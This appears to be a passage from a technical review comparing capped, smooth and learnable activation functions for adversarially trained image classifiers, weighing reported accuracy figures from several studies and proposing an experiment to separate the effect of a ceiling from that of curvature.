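A fault usually does harm by making one value enormous, while an attack moves many values slightly. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 activations with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each activation is capped at 10. A bit flip that turns one activation from 2 into 1,026 would move the sum by 102.4, but the cap reduces the faulty value to 10, so the sum moves by only 0.8. If an attacker instead shifts every activation by 0.1 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 10, and the cap has no effect as long as all the activations stay between 0 and 10.

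The two kinds of test also measure different things. A fault rate is an average over random positions and bits, so 0.44% means that about one random fault in 230 changes the answer. An attacker chooses changes deliberately and needs only one to succeed.

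## Smooth and learnable activations under adversarial training

A cap changes how a neuron responds to large inputs. Other researchers have reshaped the activation near zero, where ReLU has its kink, or learned its shape during training. They usually used adversarial training and tested with AutoAttack or long runs of PGD, so their robustness figures are more reliable than most figures for capped networks. Few of these functions have a ceiling. The main exception is RCR-AF, the clipped softplus of Yu, Wang and colleagues, which beat ReLU on clean accuracy after standard training and on robust accuracy after adversarial training. The ceiling's share of that gain depends on how much a smooth bend achieves alone.

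### Removing the kink on ImageNet

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as a neuron's input crosses zero. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that this jump is especially harmful in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to construct the attacked images and to update the weights.

The ResNet-50s in the table were trained on ImageNet against a one-step attack at ℓ∞ 4/255 and tested with 200-step PGD. The neurons in the first four networks always computed ReLU, but some gradient calculations used the slope of a softplus, (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx)) with α = 10. This slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. The last two networks used a smooth function throughout.

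| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| Swish | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Better gradients made the training attack stronger, which raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, as stronger training attacks usually do. Better weight updates raised both kinds of accuracy. Xie and colleagues could not get the same result from ReLU with more computation. A two-step training attack added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Training for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

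SmoothReLU has one learnable parameter per layer and outputs zero for all negative inputs, so its gain cannot come from passing on negative signals. A test with ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and a · (eˣ − 1) for negative ones, measures the effect of a kink more directly. ELU's slope jumps from a to 1 at zero, so the function is smooth only when a = 1. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% at a = 1 to 33.2% at a = 2. The jump at a = 2 is as large as ReLU's, and the robust accuracy is almost the same. A variant that stays smooth for every a lost at most 0.5 points. If kinks cause the loss, a capped ReLU should be harder to train adversarially than ReLU, because it has a second kink at its ceiling, but Xie and colleagues did not test one.

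The gains do not appear to come from masked gradients. The Swish network's accuracy fell steadily from 48.7% under 5-step PGD to 42.3% under 200 steps, and attacks with a budget of 16/255 defeated it completely. The ImageNet tests did not include AutoAttack, though, so the true robust accuracy may be somewhat lower than 42.3%.

Xie and colleagues describe the extra robustness as free, but their baseline is an adversarially trained ReLU network. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 with standard training reached 76.8% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this by 8.0 points with ReLU and 7.1 points with Swish. The drop was only 1.9 points in EfficientNet-L1, a far larger network, which had 84.1% clean accuracy after standard training and 82.2% after smooth adversarial training. The adversarially trained version had 58.6% accuracy under PGD.

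### A weaker trend on CIFAR-10

Smooth activations helped less consistently on small images. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. Compared with ReLU, softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, both with similar clean accuracy. Swish, the best function on ImageNet, did worse than ReLU, as did ELU, and both had higher error even on the training images.

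Gowal and colleagues compared six activations in a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a stronger 10-step attack. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

| Activation | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| Leaky ReLU | 85.21% / 51.00% | 90.77% / 58.55% |
| Swish | 85.60% / 51.40% | 91.03% / 59.54% |
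| GELU | 85.67% / 50.66% | 91.09% / 59.37% |
| Softplus | 83.59% / 50.61% | 89.87% / 57.83% |
| ELU | 81.87% / 49.20% | 89.13% / 56.48% |

Gowal and colleagues trained the ReLU network ten times. Without extra data, its clean accuracy varied by about 1.2 points between runs and its robust accuracy by about 0.2. The clean accuracy of Swish and GELU is therefore indistinguishable from ReLU's, but their gains of about one point in robust accuracy with extra data are probably real. Softplus and ELU are also smooth, but they did worse than ReLU both with and without extra data, so Gowal and colleagues concluded that smoothness does not reliably help and that ReLU remains a good choice.

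In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), Singla, Singla and colleagues defined an activation's curvature, or how sharply it bends, as its largest second derivative. Curvature is 0.5 for Swish, 0.8 for GELU and infinite for ReLU, because ReLU's slope jumps. They trained ResNet-18s against 10-step PGD and compared accuracy at the end of training with accuracy at the best checkpoint, the saved copy that did best on held-out images. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

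| Network | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 98.90% / 82.46% | 83.73% / 49.25% | 81.62% / 51.06% |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 85.79% / 56.15% | 80.55% / 48.91% | 80.57% / 49.41% |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 98.58% / 79.87% | 51.58% / 18.81% | 51.05% / 25.91% |
| CIFAR-100, Swish | 68.73% / 37.81% | 52.65% / 24.29% | 52.18% / 25.82% |

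On CIFAR-10, Swish shrank the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 33 to 7 points by lowering training accuracy, without raising test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Swish's robust accuracy was 5.5 points higher than ReLU's at the end of training, but stopping the ReLU network at its best checkpoint removed that lead. Swish was still about one point ahead in clean accuracy. A smooth activation therefore mainly protects a network from the effects of training too long, and early stopping does much the same.

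### Letting training choose the shape

If the best bend depends on the data and the network, training could find it. Tavakoli, Agostinelli and Baldi had proposed SPLASH in 2020, a piecewise linear activation whose slopes training adjusts, with the aim of improving both accuracy and robustness. They tested its robustness without adversarial training, so it belongs with the capped networks as evidence. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, combined learnable functions with adversarial training. Their main proposal is PSSiLU, a variant of Swish:

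PSSiLU(x) = x · (σ(αx) − β) / (1 − β)

Here σ is the sigmoid. The parameter α sets how sharply the function bends, and β lets negative inputs produce positive outputs. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, an input of −2 gives 0.52, whereas Swish gives −0.24. All neurons share α and β, so the function adds two parameters to the network. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031.

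| Network | Training images | ReLU | PSSiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 82.29% / 44.58% | 81.85% / 44.70% |
| ResNet-18 | plus 6 million generated | 82.83% / 53.67% | 84.79% / 58.21% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 83.39% / 45.98% | 86.02% / 48.26% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | plus 6 million generated | 85.92% / 59.27% | 87.02% / 61.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | plus 500,000 photographs | 89.4% / 55.5% | 86.4% / 53.8% |

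PSSiLU's largest gain over ReLU, 4.54 points of robust accuracy and 2 points of clean accuracy, came in the smaller network trained with generated images. The gain disappeared without those images, and in the larger network PSSiLU had lower clean and robust accuracy than ReLU when the extra images were real photographs. Dai and colleagues suggest that learnable functions fit the training set more closely and so need more data to avoid overfitting.

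Dai and colleagues' ReLU baselines are also weak. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 with ReLU and no extra data had 50.80% accuracy under attack, higher than Dai and colleagues' ReLU and PSSiLU networks. Dai and colleagues trained each of these networks once and chose the checkpoint that did best under PGD on the test images, which makes every figure slightly too high.

A penalty on β drove it to zero, which turned PSSiLU into Swish with an adjustable α. Dai and colleagues also trained that simpler function directly, and on ResNet-18 with generated images it reached 55.20% under AutoAttack, three points below PSSiLU. They think the spare parameter helped training find better weights, but the results come from single runs, so some of the difference may be chance. In the softplus and Swish networks, training raised α, which moved the functions towards ReLU's sharp bend. A softplus ResNet-18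 trained with generated images had 79.44% clean and 49.41% robust accuracy with α fixed at 1, compared with 84.56% and 56.78% when α was learned.

One of their learnable functions, ReBLU, comes close to a learnable cap. It gives zero for negative inputs and, for positive ones,

ReBLU(x) = x + α · (√(x² + 1) − 1)

ReBLU is identical to ReLU at α = 0. At α = −1 its output levels off at a soft ceiling of 1 as x grows, and values in between bend the function downwards without bounding it. α was learned during training and became negative in some networks and positive in others, so training did not consistently move towards a ceiling. On CIFAR-10, with and without generated images, ReBLU's AutoAttack accuracy was 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than ReLU's, and its clean accuracy differed by between −1.1 and +0.8 points. In separate tests on standard-trained networks, Dai and colleagues found clear trends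 when they varied the response to negative inputs or the sharpness of the bend, but none when they varied the response to large positive inputs, which is the only part a cap changes.

### RCR-AF's two results

Yu, Wang and colleagues tested RCR-AF in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They ran standard training for 200 epochs with AutoAugment, a fixed recipe for altering the training images, and reported the best of three runs for each activation function. At α = 43, RCR-AF reached 96.50% clean accuracy, compared with 95.98% for ReLU, 95.77% for GELU and 94.99% for Swish. Its accuracy rose clearly as α increased from 5 to 20 and declined once α passed 50.

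The lead over ReLU is 52 of the 10,000 test images. Some of it is probably luck, because RCR-AF had three runs at each of many values of α, with the winner chosen by test accuracy, while ReLU had only three runs in all.

For robustness, they trained for 400 epochs against PGD, averaged the weights over training, and tested with AutoAttack. RCR-AF reached 51.96% robust accuracy at α = 36, compared with 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. Their figure for Swish is 47.45% in the text but 49.36% in a caption. The baseline figures are again the best of three runs, while each RCR-AF setting had a single run.

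RCR-AF's 2.1-point lead is too large to be explained by luck alone. If robust accuracy varies between runs as much as it did for Gowal and colleagues' ReLU network, the best of 46 runs, one for every whole number from 5 to 50, would typically beat the average by about 0.5 points.

Yu, Wang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy after adversarial training. Methods such as TRADES can gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, and without that figure we cannot tell whether RCR-AF did the same.

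The experiments also can't show which part of the function helped, because with γ fixed, every change in α moves the ceiling and the bend together. The last column of the table assumes that a neuron's inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

| α | Ceiling (γ/α) | Curvature (α/4) | Inputs above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.3 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 5 | 0.04% |
| 36 (best robust accuracy) | 1.85 | 9 | 3.2% |
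| 43 (best clean accuracy) | 1.55 | 10.75 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 1.33 | 12.5 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 25 | 25% |

### The same bend without a ceiling

In March 2026, three of the same four researchers, Yu, Su and Zhu, published a study of curvature. They compared three families of activation functions, each with an adjustable parameter α. The first is softplus. Multiplying its slope by x gives the second, Swish, and repeating the step gives the third. Their curvatures are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for many values of α in each family, using DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with heavy data augmentation. At the same α, the three families had quite different robust accuracy, but at the same curvature, they had nearly equal robust accuracy if the curvature was below 15. Robustness peaked at curvatures between 4 and 10. The same range was best with two other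 training methods, in a WideResNet-28-10 and on CIFAR-100.

| Activation | Curvature | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third function, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

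The best function gained 2.0 points of clean accuracy and 3.4 points of robust accuracy over ReLU in a single network. These results also come from single runs, and only the three functions in the last rows had their shape tuned, but the robust gain is far larger than the usual variation between runs. The clean accuracy is still nearly nine points below the 95.98% that Yu, Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached with ReLU after standard training.

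The 2026 formulas omit the clipping step and γ, so the softplus row is RCR-AF without its cap. Softplus gained 3.2 points of robust accuracy over ReLU, compared with 2.1 for RCR-AF. RCR-AF's most robust setting, α = 36, has a curvature of 9, which is inside the favoured range, so curvature could account for the whole 2025 gain. However, the two studies used different training recipes, and ReLU itself scored 1.6 points higher in the 2026 study, so the cap may still have a small effect in either direction.

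The clean accuracy results are consistent with this. After standard training without a ceiling, clean accuracy fell when the curvature dropped below 4. This matches the rise in RCR-AF's clean accuracy between α = 5 and α = 20, where its curvature goes from 1.25 to 5. The decline above α = 50 looks more like an effect of the ceiling. As α grows, an unclipped softplus approaches ReLU, so its accuracy should approach ReLU's, while RCR-AF's ceiling cuts off a growing share of the signal.

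### Why curvature might matter

Yu, Su and Zhu explain the favoured range through the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly it changes when the weights move. Take a hidden neuron with input x, incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, and let z = wx be the neuron's weighted input, f the network's output and y the target. For the loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative with respect to w is

(v · σ′(z) · x)² + (f − y) · v · σ″(z) · x²

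Here σ is the activation function. The second term grows with the function's curvature and with the network's error, which stays large in adversarial training. Earlier studies had linked sharp minima to poorer performance on new data. Yu, Su and Zhu measured the typical size of these second derivatives and found it lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10, which supports the explanation. However, they measured standard-trained networks, while the favoured range for robustness comes from adversarially trained ones.

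Rescaling the weights can offset a change in α, just as it can offset a change in the height of a cap, so softplus networks with curvatures of 0.25 and 7 can compute exactly the same functions. The favoured range must therefore depend on the size of the inputs that a training recipe gives to each neuron, and batch normalization may keep that size similar across the networks in the study. For RCR-AF, the product of ceiling and curvature is γ/4, or about 16.7, whatever the value of α. Only changing γ moves the ceiling relative to the bend, and Yu, Wang and colleagues never varied it.

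Other experiments only partly fit the range. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues got their best result from Swish, which has a curvature of 0.5, and their smallest gain from the softplus with α = 10, which has a curvature of 2.5. Singla and colleagues found that low curvature prevents overfitting, whereas the 2026 study puts the optimum much higher. Perhaps low curvature helps mainly when nothing else controls overfitting, and DAJAT's augmentation already does that. Dai and colleagues' WideResNet results are consistent with this explanation, since ordinary Swish beat ReLU by 1.5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 alone but lost to it by 4.2 points with generated images. Gowal and colleagues' results are not, since Swish's lead grew with extra data.

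### An experiment to separate the ceiling from the bend

Neither paper by this group compares RCR-AF with the same function unclipped. The comparison needs four networks, trained with one recipe:

| | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Kink at zero | ReLU | Capped ReLU, t = 1.85 |
| Smooth bend, α = 36 | Softplus | RCR-AF |

If the bend produces the gain, softplus and RCR-AF will score about the same, and both will beat ReLU. If the ceiling produces it, RCR-AF will beat softplus, and the capped ReLU will probably beat ReLU. A second series could hold α at 36 and vary γ, which moves the ceiling without changing the bend. The ceiling is 1 when γ is 36 and 3 when γ is 108.

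Each network needs a measurement of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. It also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, in case the flat part of the activation function hides useful gradients. The adaptive attack could compute gradients with the slope of the unclipped softplus, much as Xie and colleagues used a smooth slope with ReLU. Given the variation that Gowal and colleagues measured, three runs per network would be enough to detect a half-point difference in robust accuracy. Yu, Wang and colleagues report about 28 hours per adversarial training run on one older graphics card, so twelve runs would take about two weeks on the same machine.

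### Eleven activations under a one-step attack

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (December 2025) compared eleven activations and found instead that ReLU is usually the best choice. The researchers trained modified ResNet-18s on PGD images and noisy images from CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, for seven of the activations. RReLU gives negative inputs a small random slope during training, TELU is a smooth function similar to Swish, and CELU is the always-smooth variant of ELU.

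| Activation | Decaying learning rate | Fixed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 80.90% / 50.67% | 77.08% / 67.96% |
| Softplus | 74.92% / 58.86% | 79.39% / 49.72% |
| CELU | 77.85% / 57.64% | 82.61% / 42.02% |
| RReLU | 78.04% / 57.60% | 78.71% / 67.00% |
| TELU | 80.68% / 53.74% | 80.28% / 52.40% |
| HardTanh | 69.22% / 47.55% | 72.56% / 58.54% |
| GELU | 81.86% / 37.54% | 80.27% / 38.25% |

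The argument for ReLU is that no other function beat it on both clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM. With a fixed learning rate, ReLU had the highest accuracy under FGSM, but nine of the other ten functions had higher clean accuracy. With a decaying rate, four functions had higher accuracy than ReLU under FGSM.

The accuracies under attack are a poor guide to robustness because FGSM takes only one step and the researchers added random noise to the test images to disrupt the perturbation. The noise had a standard deviation three times the attack's budget. With ReLU and a decaying learning rate, adding noise to the training and test images raised accuracy under FGSM from 47.05% to 55.95%. An attacker who knew about the noise could average gradients over many noisy copies, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-winners networks. The results are also unstable. The paper reports the ReLU network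 with noise and a decaying rate twice, apparently with the same settings, and the accuracies under FGSM differ by 5.3 points. Its clean accuracy for standard training, 99.26%, is about four points higher than other researchers get from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which casts some doubt on its other results.

HardTanh, the one bounded function in the comparison, still had the lowest clean accuracy of all eleven functions at both learning rates, 4.5 and 11.7 points below ReLU. In a further series with 100 epochs and stronger training attacks, it was 13 to 20 points below ReLU. One of those runs had 59.18% clean accuracy and 59.09% under FGSM. Such a small drop almost certainly means that the attack failed to find effective perturbations, as HardTanh is flat beyond −1 and 1 and so gives the attack few gradients to follow.
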